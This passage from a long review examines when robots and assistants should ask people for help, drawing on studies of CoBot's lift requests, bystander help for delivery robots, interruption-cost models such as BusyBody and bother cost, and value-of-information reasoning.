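None of the changes was statistically significant. Bajones and colleagues conclude that even frequent malfunctions did little harm to people's opinions of the robot. But perceived intelligence fell in both kinds of pair and recovered once the failures stopped, so a modest, temporary drop seems more likely than none. Every pair's robot asked for help when it failed, so the drop could have come from the failures, the requests or both.

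People helped on all 112 occasions, although one pair did so only after the experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. They soon found the frequent requests annoying. Their help is poor evidence of trust, because they needed the robot to finish the task.

A robot that needs help probably looks worse than one that can manage alone. In *Flailing, Hailing, Prevailing*, Reig, Carter and colleagues (2021) found that people trusted a system more and thought it more competent when a robot recovered from a failure by itself than when a second robot took over. It is less clear how needing help compares with giving up. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, trust did not differ significantly whether or not the walking robot called its supervisor for help.

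### Admitting doubt without asking

An assistant can also reveal a limit by hedging its answer. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...".

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people's willingness to rely on an answer varied widely with its opening phrase. They would rely on it 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is too large for that.

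An assistant reveals that it lacks information both when it hedges and when it asks a clarifying question, but hedges seem to make people rely on it less and clarifying questions seem to make them rely on it more. A hedge gives the person a reason to check the answer, whereas a clarifying question can make the doubt seem resolved before the answer arrives. These results come from separate experiments with different tasks, so a direct comparison could produce a different result.

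Lower reliance is useful only if the assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong. If the desk robot said "I'm not sure" about every sheet, the owner would have to check them all, just as if it had said nothing. Explaining a decision isn't a safe substitute for admitting doubt. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. An owner who hears "I recycled this because it was a duplicate" might not look for the pencilled figures that made that copy worth keeping.

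### Difficulty, earlier failures and time

Differences in how hard the task seemed could explain some of the conflicting results. People rated the robot Simon as more intelligent when it asked questions, but Simon was learning, and people don't expect a learner to know the answers already. The Lego robot asked for help with journeys it had made without trouble a few minutes earlier, so its users had good reason to think the task was easy for it. In that case, the Bayesian example predicts that users will have a lower opinion of the robot when it asks for help.

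A robot's earlier failures can also affect whether people help it, especially if those failures were dangerous. *Interaction needs and opportunities for failing robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019) had people watch a robot pack groceries and let them help it. About 81% helped normally, but only 60% did after the robot had seemed to damage property or threaten someone. The Lego robot's failures were harmless and could be fixed with a push, which may be one reason people kept helping it.

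These differences favour asking before a mistake and making the difficulty visible in the question. "There are figures pencilled on this, so I can't tell if you need it" shows the owner why the sheet is hard to judge, as the warning about similar cans did in the story about Chris. Including the reason makes the question take longer to hear, and no experiment has tested whether the gain in respect is worth the extra seconds.

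The robot experiments were also too short for people to learn how reliable a robot was when it didn't ask. In the example with 100 sheets, a robot that asks about the sheets it is likely to get wrong makes about one mistake in every 20 it handles without asking, while one that asks at random makes four. An owner would probably notice that difference after a few weeks, but the two robots could easily look the same on the first morning.

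## Will office workers and passers-by stop to help a robot?

Someone whose desk is being tidied by a robot has some reason to answer its questions. But a robot that carries post around an office building often needs help from people who aren't expecting post and gain nothing by stopping.

### A robot without arms

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied this question with CoBot, a wheeled robot that ran errands in their building. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes symbiotic autonomy, a design in which the robot does tasks for people and they help it in return. The robot works unsupervised and decides for itself when it needs help. People then do something for it or give it information, without taking over the steering.

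CoBot had no arms, so it couldn't open doors, pick up objects or press lift buttons. It also sometimes lost track of where it was. It used Wi-Fi signals to estimate its position and kept a large set of guesses about where it might be. The researchers defined two signs of trouble: the guesses were too spread out, or they called for different next moves. For example, 70 guesses out of 100 might call for carrying on down the corridor and 30 for turning left. CoBot could ask for help on either sign, only when both occurred, or on just one of them. Disagreement about the next move seems the better reason to ask. If the guesses differ only on whether the robot has gone 10 or 12 metres down a corridor, it will carry on in both cases, so an answer wouldn't change its next move.

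*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues) describes two weeks in which an improved CoBot served four floors for two hours every weekday. People used a website to have it deliver messages, carry objects, escort visitors or go to a room.

CoBot had to ask for help several times to ride a lift. Outside the lift, it said "Please push the up/down button", asked which of the two lifts was going its way, and asked someone to hold the door. Once inside, it asked someone to press the button for its floor and tell it when it had arrived. If that person named the wrong floor, CoBot detected the mistake after getting out and had to ask for help again. After five minutes without help, it emailed the researchers.

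CoBot completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, and spent almost a third of that time waiting for people. It waited 78 minutes for people who had ordered a task or were at its destination, 62 minutes for help with the lift, and 36 minutes for people to get out of its way. For the 66 tasks that involved the lift, it waited an average of just under a minute each for lift help.

Veloso and colleagues take this as support for symbiotic autonomy, because people helped a robot that could then do things for them. But people who had never ordered a task helped too, so the prospect of a return favour can't fully explain it. Helping took almost no effort for anyone already taking the lift, and in the first days some people followed the robot around to see what it did.

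### Wait at the lift or knock on a door

If nobody comes to the lift, the robot can go and find someone in an office. That may be quicker, but it interrupts someone's work and makes them walk to the lift and back. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, cite an earlier study with Anind Dey in which office workers were willing to leave their offices for jobs such as moving chairs out of a robot's way. However, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, report that in Rosenthal's research 37% of office occupants noticed a robot that needed help but did not interact with it.

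Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people to find out whom the robot should ask. Most thought it should look for someone at the place where it needed help before going to an office (60% for the lift and 80% for making coffee). 80% said they would be more likely to leave their office to help if the robot had already tried there.

Three quarters of respondents said the robot should choose the person nearer the lift. Some of the others preferred someone further away if the robot would pass that person first. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4% said they would come from anywhere in the building. Respondents expected to be less willing to help if they were in a meeting, if the robot had asked them recently, or if it had asked them often that week.

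They were also less willing to help again if their help had turned out to be unnecessary. If they reached the lift and nobody else was there, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with only 47% if someone who could have pressed the button had turned up in the meantime. These are predictions about an imaginary robot from people who had answered an advertisement for research participants, and people may be more generous in a survey than when they are busy.

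Rosenthal and Veloso built these preferences into a method with four steps:

1. Go to the lift and ask anyone there for help.
2. If nobody has agreed after a set time, estimate the cost of asking at each office.
3. Go to the office with the lowest cost, ask the occupant, and return to the lift together if they agree.
4. If the occupant is out, refuses or doesn't answer, cross that office off and choose again.

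The set time comes from a standard puzzle about whether to rent or buy skis when you don't know how often you will ski. A safe rule is to rent until you have spent the price of a pair, and then buy. By the same rule, if finding a helper in an office usually takes three minutes, the robot should wait at the lift for three minutes before going to the offices. At worst it takes six minutes, twice as long as if it had gone there at once.

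The researchers had also considered predicting when someone would arrive, but a robot using that prediction never left the lift. If people arrive at random, the chance that someone will come in the next minute is the same after ten minutes as at the start, so a robot that had reason to wait at first would always have reason to keep waiting.

Leaving out the possibility that the helper tries and fails, the cost of choosing an office is

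cost = T + a[I + w(B + hU) + (1 − w)R] + (1 − a)R

T is the cost of travelling to the office, and a is the chance that the occupant is in. I is the cost of interrupting them, and w is the chance that they agree to help. B is the cost of their walk to the lift. U is the cost of having brought them for nothing if someone else is at the lift when they get there, and h is the chance of that happening. R is the cost of having to try elsewhere. To calculate R exactly, the robot would have to plan for every order in which it might visit the remaining offices, so the researchers used a fixed number higher than the cost of any successful request.

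Suppose the robot is choosing between a busy person nearby and a less busy one further away. The numbers are invented, and the penalties are in points.

| | Near office | Far office |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to the office (T) | 20 | 50 |
| Chance that the occupant is in (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of interrupting (I) | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that the occupant agrees (w) | 30% | 80% |
| Occupant's walk to the lift (B) | 20 | 50 |
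| Chance that someone else is at the lift (h) | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of a wasted trip (U) | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of trying elsewhere (R) | 200 | 200 |
| **Expected cost** | **210** | **158** |

The robot should go to the far office, although it is more than twice as far away, because the person in the near one will probably refuse. Suppose the person in the far office has already helped several times this week, so that the cost of interrupting them has risen to 30 and their chance of agreeing has dropped to 40%. The total cost of the far office is then 227 points, and the robot should try the near one. The method spreads requests around to some extent, but only once a helper has started to lose patience.

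In simulations of a corridor with 28 offices, a robot that only waited at the lift took an average of 5 minutes to get help on one floor and 10 on another. A robot that always went straight to the offices almost always found help within 3 minutes. One that combined the two methods was faster than only waiting. It was slower than always going to the offices, but it halved the number of offices visited on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one.

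The number of interruptions the robot avoids by waiting depends mainly on how often someone turns up during the wait. If people arrive at random, someone comes within a three-minute wait about 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% on the quieter one. A robot in a building where hardly anyone uses the lift would interrupt nearly as many office workers as one that never waited.

The real CoBot's results are harder to interpret. When it only waited, it got help within about a minute on average, much sooner than the lift's usual traffic would suggest. Rosenthal and Veloso attribute this to curiosity about a new robot. By the time they tried the combined method, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before setting off for an office. They count this as an improvement on 5 to 10 minutes, but the 190 seconds don't include the search that followed,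 and no real robot had needed 5 to 10 minutes. They also don't report how many office workers agreed to help. The drop in curiosity may be the more useful finding for anyone planning to rely on helpers, since a trial in the first fortnight could make people seem far more willing than they will be later.

### Some people help and others don't

The earlier model, which gives each person an availability and an accuracy, was meant to let a robot learn from experience who tends to help. A lost robot has trouble learning this. If nobody answers, it can't be sure whose door it is at, so it lowers its estimate of availability for everyone it might have asked. As Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge, this can lower the estimate for someone who always answers when it was a neighbour who didn't. The model also treats availability as fixed, although the same person may help while making coffee and refuse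 ten minutes before a deadline.

Nanavati and colleagues separated the effect of the person on helping from the effect of the situation. They paid 140 people to play an IT administrator who walked between rooms in a virtual office, fixing computers under time pressure. A new mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They could agree, click "Can't Help" or ignore it.

Each player met the robot 20 times, and the researchers varied how busy the player was at each meeting. In free time, players had no deadline. At medium busyness, they had barely enough time to help and still finish their own task, and at high busyness they had barely enough time for the task alone. The robot asked some players for help at every meeting and others at only one meeting in five.

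Players led the robot to the right room 29% of the 1,260 times it asked, declined 21% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time. The rest of the attempts were mistakes or went wrong.

The researchers fitted a model to these choices:

P(helps) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here b is busyness (0 in free time, 1/7 at medium and 1/3 at high), and ρ is the share of recent meetings at which the robot asked for help. The person's helpfulness, h, is 0 for an average person and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. The table shows the formula's predictions for an average person and for people one standard deviation below and above average.

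| | Less helpful person | Average person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Medium busyness, robot asks 1 time in 5 | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Medium busyness, robot asks every time | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| High busyness, robot asks 1 time in 5 | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| High busyness, robot asks every time | under 1% | 1% | 8% |

A helpful person with hardly any time to spare is about as likely to help as an average person with nothing to do. Frequent requests put off only busy people. This partly contradicts the survey, in which people expected frequency to matter in general. The relationship with frequency was also uneven, so the exact effect of asking more often is uncertain.

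The players' behaviour varied, and so did their reasons. One thought the robot should ask the employees responsible for it, and another thought it should already know the building. A third felt sorry for it: "We've all been the new girl once." Some helped only if the room was on their way.

The robot can't observe h directly. In the researchers' planning method, the robot starts by assuming that a stranger is average and updates this estimate after each response. The updates are cautious because a refusal may have nothing to do with the person's character. The robot may also ask someone it knows little about partly to learn how helpful they are.

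The researchers tested this method on another 100 people. Half compared it with a method based only on the situation (busyness and past requests), and half with one based only on the person. The averages below are for 20 meetings with each robot.

| | Person and situation | Situation only | Person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Requests that brought help | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
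| Requests that did not | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Correct rooms reached | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Overall score | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The robot that considered both made significantly fewer requests, and far fewer of them failed. Its overall score was about 1.5 times as high as the others'. The score added one point for each correct room and subtracted 0.2 for each request, so that ratio depends on the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the robot's lead would have been only 11% to 13%, and the differences in rooms reached were not significant. The robot mainly benefited people by sparing them requests they would have turned down. One player noticed that it "stayed away after telling it no".

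Players knew they were in a game and that there was nobody else in the virtual office to ask. A physical robot would also have to recognise individuals and judge how busy they were from cues such as their walking speed, and mistakes at either task would reduce the advantage.

### Passers-by with no stake in the robot

An office worker might have a reason to help a robot, since they may want it to bring them something one day. Cero, an earlier office robot, fetched and carried things for people with impaired mobility and sometimes needed someone to load or unload an object. But the bystanders it might ask had no dealings with it and weren't allowed to use it. Delivery robots on the street also need help from people who aren't their users when they can't press the button at a pedestrian crossing.

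Nanavati and colleagues cite *Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016), a study of politeness strategies for robots that need help, as evidence that people are more likely to help a robot that asks politely. They gave their mail robot negative politeness, which treats a request as an imposition and makes it easy to refuse, as in "Sorry to trouble you, but could you hold the door if you have a moment?" They also list studies in which people were more willing to help if the robot gave a reason, said that the matter was urgent or needed less help.

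Politeness may not be enough to get people to help a robot, though. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* describes an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which people responded well to a human's request made over a remote link but ignored a robot's commands.

A robot can also ask without words. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), 17 people acted out encounters between stuck robots and pedestrians. Their ideas included addressing a particular bystander, showing what the robot was trying to do, and displaying emotion.

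Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, tried turning a robot's request for help into a game. In virtual reality, 24 people met a delivery robot that was blocked by pedestrians, needed someone to press a crossing button, or was stuck and needed a push. It asked for help by speaking, showing emotion, or projecting a game onto the ground. In the game version, the stuck robot projected Pac-Man in front of itself and ghosts further ahead, so a person pushing the robot was also chasing the ghosts.

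The games made people more willing to help, especially when helping took more physical effort. People found the spoken requests less polite and more uncomfortable. They sympathized with the emotional robot but had less confidence in its abilities. The result for speech suggests that even a well-worded request may feel like pressure when a machine says it to a stranger in the street. This doesn't contradict the research on politeness, which compares one wording with another.

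The games might not work for long. People in a virtual street aren't late for anything, and each game was new to them. CoBot lost much of its appeal once people in the building got used to it, and somebody who passes the same stuck robot every morning could tire of Pac-Man even sooner.

On real streets, people often help robots without being asked. Yu and colleagues cite observations from Tallinn by Dobrosovestnova and colleagues, who saw passers-by clear snow from in front of delivery robots or give them a gentle push. Such help was common there, and people seemed to enjoy giving it. Elsewhere, pedestrians moved obstacles out of the way, and a window cleaner stopped work to let robots through. However, some people bullied robots.

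Field observations like these show that people sometimes help robots unprompted, but not how likely any one passer-by is to stop. A robot on a busy pavement may get help within a minute even if 99 people in 100 walk past. A crowd could also make each person less likely to help, as it does when a human needs help. Papenmeier, Korbanka and colleagues studied this bystander effect with robots in an online experiment (*Helping Robots in the Presence of Bystanders*).

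### Who pays for the help

When CoBot carries a printout between floors, the person who ordered it saves a trip, while a stranger presses the lift buttons. The assumption behind symbiotic autonomy is that these favours even out, because today's helper can order something tomorrow. That is plausible in a building where everyone can use the robot, but the favours don't even out for anyone who never uses it. When a passer-by helps a delivery robot on the street, the customer and the delivery company benefit. Yu and colleagues cite research that describes help for commercial robots as invisible labour.

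The formula for choosing an office has the same weakness. It adds the robot's travel to the helper's inconvenience as if both fell on the same person, so a robot using it could interrupt a stranger to save its user a few minutes. A designer who objects to that could give the stranger's time more weight than the user's.

A robot that learns who is helpful spreads its requests less evenly. Nanavati and colleagues warn that their robot could burden women in particular, because research suggests that women tend to be more helpful than men or that people expect them to be. They suggest penalizing the robot for asking the same person repeatedly.

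However, asking everyone equally often would not divide the work equally. Suppose a robot needs help 20 times a week in a corridor of ten people, two of whom agree 90% of the time and eight 10% of the time. If it asks only the willing pair, it makes about 22 requests, and each of the two helps 10 times. If it asks all ten equally often, it needs about 77 requests, and the willing pair still provide 69% of the help. The other eight get nearly eight requests each and refuse almost all of them. Asking everyone therefore reduces the pair's work by less than a third but more than triples the total number of interruptions.

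A weekly limit on how often each person has to help would protect the willing pair better than asking everyone equally often, but the robot would then have to persuade the others or leave some tasks undone. It is probably fairer to first ask the people who ordered the task or are waiting for it, as CoBot did for loading and unloading. Sometimes the robot can also manage without help. Veloso and colleagues trained CoBot to read the floor numbers inside the lift with its camera, so it would need to ask another passenger only when the camera failed.

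## How can the cost of a question be measured and put into a number?

A robot that compares two offices needs a number for the cost of interrupting each occupant. The 40 and 10 points in that example were arbitrary. A real robot could base its numbers on how long a question takes, how much people say they would pay to avoid it, how they rate it, or what they do to escape it.

### Time, stated prices, ratings and choices

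The simplest method is to multiply the time a question takes by the wage of the person who answers it. At $30 an hour, a second costs about 0.8 cents. If a person takes five seconds to answer and eight more to get back into the paragraph they were on, the question costs about 11 cents.

This method suits paid annotators best. By this measure, a learner that needs labels for 100 sentences at a minute each costs more than one that needs 150 at half a minute each. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) built an hourly cost model from a study of annotators and used it to estimate how long each sentence would take. The best way to choose sentences depended on how they measured cost. Settles, Craven and Friedland studied real annotation times the same year and found that some items take much longer than others, and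 that the time can depend on the annotator as well as the item.

Measuring the cost of a question only in time leaves out strain. In the experiment by Mark and colleagues, people saved 15 seconds on their emails per question, which would count as a gain of about 12 cents despite the added stress.

Some of the cost can also fall on whoever does the interrupting. In *Do Interruptions Pay Off?* (2020), ads that interrupted people testing a computer game significantly lowered the price they would pay for a product with the advertiser's brand. A wage calculation would not include this loss. The experiment found no conclusive evidence that some control over when the ads appeared reduced it.

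Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give to avoid an interruption. It can cover irritation as well as lost time, and because it is in dollars, an agent can compare it with the value of an answer. But people are usually asked about a hypothetical payment, and they don't always know how much interruptions affect them. The office workers whose computers Iqbal and Horvitz logged were away from their work for longer than they realised. The amount people say they would pay also depends on their income. An assistant shared by a director and a trainee would nearly always interrupt the trainee if it considered only the dollar amounts.

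Ratings given at the moment of interruption record a feeling before the person forgets it. But nobody knows how many dollars or minutes it is worth to lower someone's annoyance from 5 to 4, and one person's 4 may be another's 6. Asking for the rating also interrupts the person again, and the busiest people are probably the least likely to reply.

One advantage of estimating the cost of a question from people's choices is that they live with the results. Suppose a coding assistant shows 30 permission prompts in a session, and its user thinks the protection is worth $3. If the user switches the prompts off, each must cost that user more than 10 cents on average. But a user who thinks the assistant never makes serious mistakes would switch them off even if each one cost a tenth of a cent. So although a quarter of Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, we can't use that figure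 to estimate what a prompt costs without knowing how much protection those users thought they were giving up.

An ignored question is even harder to interpret, because the person may have been busy, not heard it, or not known the answer. An experimenter can price interruptions more cleanly by paying people for a dull task, interrupting only some of them, and measuring how much extra pay keeps the interrupted people working as long as the others.

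### A price for each state of attention

People would pay more to avoid a question in mid-sentence than over coffee, so one price per person isn't enough. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) therefore combines stated prices with a model that estimates what the person is doing. It describes an earlier Microsoft system that distinguished about fifteen states of attention, such as concentrated work alone, conversation, driving and sleep. The user stated a price for each kind of interruption in each state, since a phone call disturbs people more than a small silent alert.

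The system can't be certain which state the user is in, so it calculates the expected cost of interruption:

expected cost = Σ P(state | evidence) × cost of this interruption in that state

With three states, the calculation might look like this.

| State | Probability | Stated price | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating | 0.5 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Light work | 0.3 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Free | 0.2 | $0.10 | $0.02 |
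| **Expected cost** | | | **$2.32** |

A system that considered only the user's most likely state would use $4 and interrupt too rarely. Nearly all of the $2.32 comes from the $4 price for the concentrating state. If the user said $4 but would really pay only $2, the figure should be $1.32, so a careless answer about money can do as much harm as a poor guess about the state.

Horvitz and Apacible trained their models on data from the office workers who labelled videos of themselves, replacing the detailed states with high, medium and low cost. The models estimated the cost for every two seconds of work, and the table shows how often the estimates matched the workers' own labels.

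| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53% | 37% |
| Sight and sound only | 55% | 54% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| All of these and the calendar | 73% | 64% |
| Model trained on the other person | 32% | 28% |
| Model trained on three people, including this one | 55% | 66% |

Computer activity was the most useful single source. This puts a robot without access to its owner's screen at a disadvantage, since sight and sound barely helped with the first person.

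Even the best figures are probably too high. The researchers trained the model on a random 85% of the two-second slices and tested it on the rest. The first person's label changed only 202 times in more than five hours, or about once every minute and a half, so nearly every test slice had almost identical neighbours in the training data. The model would not have such close matches for slices from a new day.

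A model trained on one person did worse on the other than random guessing. The combined model did better, but its training data included the person it was tested on, so this doesn't show how well it would work for someone new.

The formula also relies on the model's probabilities being accurate, which the share of correct top guesses doesn't fully measure. When the model gives a 50% chance that someone is concentrating, they should be concentrating about half the time, but Horvitz and Apacible don't report whether they were. Some errors matter more than others. At the prices above, mistaking concentration for light work understates the cost by $3, compared with 90 cents for mistaking light work for a free moment.

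Still, a reasonably good model could be worth having, because people's states vary so much. Achloptas and Horvitz report that a program manager spent 20% of the time in the high-cost state, 61% in the medium one and 18% in the low one. For a software developer, the shares were 29%, 48% and 23%. At the example prices, an alert at a random moment would cost the manager $1.43 on average and the developer $1.66, compared with 10 cents for either of them at a low-cost moment. (These shares don't fit the first row of the table, so the later analysis may have used different data.)

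### Asking whether it is a bad time to ask

Few people would label five hours of video to train an assistant. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) instead prompted users for labels while they worked. A small window occasionally appeared to the sound of a harp, with buttons for "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users could limit the number of prompts per hour or silence them for an hour or a day. An earlier version offered three levels of interruption cost, but users found it easier to choose between two.

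The window disappeared after 60 seconds. If the person had been using the computer or talking, the system recorded an unanswered prompt as "busy". Unlike the model by Rosenthal and colleagues, this method counts a missing answer as a sign of cost. However, a person who was tired of the prompts would also look busy.

The expected cost of an interruption is easy to calculate when a user is either busy or free. One user put the cost at a dollar when busy and at nothing when free, so a 70% chance of being busy meant an expected cost of 70 cents.

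After several weeks, the models for four Microsoft employees were right 87%, 85%, 71% and 70% of the time. The two most accurate were trained on 2,365 and 1,449 examples, and the others on fewer than 800. More examples may have improved the models, but four people are too few to tell. We also can't tell how much the models had learned, because the paper doesn't report how accurate it would be to always guess each person's more common answer. In interviews, the four employees described the prompts as somewhat annoying.

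Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, measured the cost of this kind of asking by giving each of 37 colleagues one of four versions of BusyBody for two weeks. One version asked at random, by default four times an hour. Another asked when it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that the person was busy. The other two set the cost of a prompt at $2 for a busy person and $1 for a free one, and asked only when the expected improvement in later predictions was worth more than that. One of these two could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the situation and bring them back later, which might help someone who works both at home and in an office.

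The daily cost in the table comes from multiplying the number of prompts by these prices.

| | Random | When unsure | Priced | Priced, with old answers set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 21.4 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Answered "busy" | 73% | 64% | 63% | 47% |
| Cost of prompts per day | $37 | $32 | $26 | $7 |
| Accuracy over the two weeks | 66% | 63% | 71% | 70% |
| Annoyance (1 to 10) | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

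The version that set old answers aside asked far fewer questions than the others, and its predictions were about as good. People found it less annoying than the other three combined, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Everyone also received two random prompts an hour, which the researchers used to test the models. People couldn't tell these from the other prompts, so the annoyance ratings cover both, which may have made the difference smaller.

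The model's predictions were 66% accurate. A program that always guessed "busy" would have scored about 73%, because people in the random group said they were busy that often. Such a program couldn't help choose when to interrupt, and the model's figure includes its first days, when it had little to learn from. Even so, $37 a day is a lot to pay for the model's predictions.

The $37 isn't a measured cost either, because the researchers chose the prices and never asked participants what they would pay. One participant found the prompts less annoying when life was less stressful, so even a carefully measured price for "busy" could change from week to week. Of 36 people, 22 said training was worth the effort if the system would later reduce interruptions, but 24 wanted the prompts to stop after a training period of a few days.

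### When earlier questions raise the price

All these prices depend on the present moment, so the tenth question of the afternoon costs no more than the first. Cohen, Jung and colleagues, in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, use a "bother cost" that also depends on what the person has already had to put up with. Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, gives the formulas, which two co-authors, Fleming and Cheng, had developed. Cheng's version is

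bother cost = U × A × D + g(B), where B = Σ dᵢ × 0.9^tᵢ

D is the difficulty of the new question (5 if easy, 10 if medium, 20 if hard). A is the person's state of attention (0.75 if relaxed, 1 if neutral, 1.25 if busy), and U is their unwillingness to be asked (0.5 if willing, 1 if neutral, 2 if unwilling). B is the bother from earlier questions. Each one adds its difficulty, dᵢ, which shrinks by 10% for every unit of time that has passed since the robot asked it (tᵢ is the total time passed). The function g turns B into an added cost, which is B^0.75 for a willing person, B for a neutral one and B^1.25 for an unwilling one.

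Suppose the desk robot has a medium question for an owner who is neither relaxed nor busy. It asked an easy question five minutes ago and a hard one ten minutes ago. The bother so far is 5 × 0.9⁵ + 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 9.9.

| | Willing owner | Neutral owner | Unwilling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| This question | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Added by the earlier questions | 5.6 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| **Bother cost now** | **10.6** | **19.9** | **37.6** |
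| Bother cost after ten more minutes | 7.5 | 13.5 | 24.7 |

Waiting ten minutes would save about 13 points with the unwilling owner but only 3 with the willing one. Each further question also bothers an unwilling person more than the last, and a willing person less.

These curves are assumptions. Jung explains that the constants in Fleming's version were meant to produce curves of this shape, and Cheng's version roughly copies them. Experiments only partly support the curves. The phone-survey studies had conflicting results on whether more prompts a day made people feel more burdened. In the virtual office of Nanavati and colleagues, frequent requests discouraged only busy people, but Cheng's formula adds the same amount for earlier questions however busy the person is.

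The formula also does not define its unit of time. An earlier question loses half its weight in under seven minutes if the unit is a minute, but in almost a week if it is a day. People surveyed by Rosenthal and Veloso expected to be less willing to help a robot that had asked them often that week, which suggests at least some of the effect fades slowly. A designer could use one sum that fades quickly for lost concentration and another that fades more slowly for lost patience, but would need data to set both.

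Bother points have no fixed value in dollars or minutes, so they are better for comparing people than for deciding whether to ask at all. Jung applied the idea to emergency rooms, where a system must choose which specialist to call about a patient. If it considers only expertise, it keeps calling the same few people and creates a bottleneck. Including a bother cost spreads the calls out, provided the system counts every request a specialist receives. If ten assistants each counted only their own questions, they would all set the bother cost of an exhausted doctor too low.

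### Which requests people accept

People's choices show the cost of an interruption more clearly when its benefit is known. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) set up such a case in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*. In their game, 26 people each moved a piece around a board of 36 squares, and a computer partner moved another. Both had to reach moving goals worth 10 points each, and they shared the total score. The person could see both goals, but the partner lost track of its own after the start.

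The partner could ask once per game where its goal was. If the person agreed, both lost a turn and the partner learned the goal's position. The researchers calculated how much each request would add to the shared score if accepted, after accounting for the lost turns. The table shows how often people accepted.

| Effect on the shared score | Asked in round 3 | Asked in round 5 | Asked in round 7 |
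|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 1.5 points | 16% | 16% | 41% |
| Gains 1 point | 27% | 70% | 81% |
| Gains 3.5 points | 91% | 97% | 79% |
| Gains 6 points | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The benefit of a request affected acceptance more than its timing did. Acceptance rose from 24% for harmful requests to 94% for the most useful ones, averaged over the three rounds. It rose only from 56% in round 3 to 74% in round 7, averaged over the four levels of benefit. But timing mattered a lot when the gain was small. People were three times as likely to accept a one-point gain late in the game as early on.

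These choices give a rough estimate of the gain people needed before they would accept a request. If acceptance rises in a straight line between the benefits tested, people would accept half of the requests at a gain of about 1.9 points in round 3, a gain of about 0.1 points in round 5, and a loss of 0.9 points in round 7. Someone who cared only about the shared score, and judged it perfectly, would switch from refusing to accepting at exactly zero.

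Kamar and colleagues suggest that the change comes from the person's own sacrifice, since people gave up less by losing a turn as the game went on. Whether people accepted depended more on that sacrifice than on the benefit to their partner, even though both counted equally towards the score. An agent that only adds up the team's gains and losses may therefore ask questions that people refuse, which wastes the interruption.

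In 228 of the 768 games, people believed that their partner was human, although it was always the computer. This belief made little difference when a request was clearly good or bad. But when a request would gain one point in round 3, people accepted 72% of requests from a supposed human and 27% from a computer. By the same rough calculation, the cost of a question in that round falls from 1.9 points to about 0.2 when the partner is thought to be human. People may have been less willing to do the same favour for a computer, or they may have doubted its ability to identify when a question was useful. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

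The game leaves out much of what makes real questions costly. Players knew that a request might come, did not have to resume a task such as writing a paragraph, and answered with a simple yes or no. The cost they assigned was for a lost turn, so it is weak evidence of the cost of breaking someone's concentration.

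## How should an agent weigh the cost of a question against its value?

Even a rough estimate of a question's cost can be useful, because the robot only needs to know whether the answer is worth more. Decision theorists call the worth of an answer the value of information, an idea they developed in the 1950s and 1960s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a version by Howard, which defines it as the most someone should pay to learn a fact before choosing.

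### The pencilled sheet in numbers

Suppose the desk robot estimates an 80% chance that its owner no longer needs the sheet with the pencilled figures. Recycling a sheet the owner doesn't need earns 1 point, recycling one the owner does need loses 10, and leaving the sheet on the desk scores 0. These points and the costs of asking below are illustrative.

Without asking, the robot can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points from recycling, so it should leave the sheet alone. If it asks and the owner always answers correctly, it has an 80% chance of hearing "yes" and earning a point. Otherwise it leaves the sheet and scores 0. It can therefore expect 0.8 points with the answer and 0 without it, which makes the answer worth 0.8. In general, the robot should ask if

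expected score with the answer − expected score of the best choice without it > cost of asking

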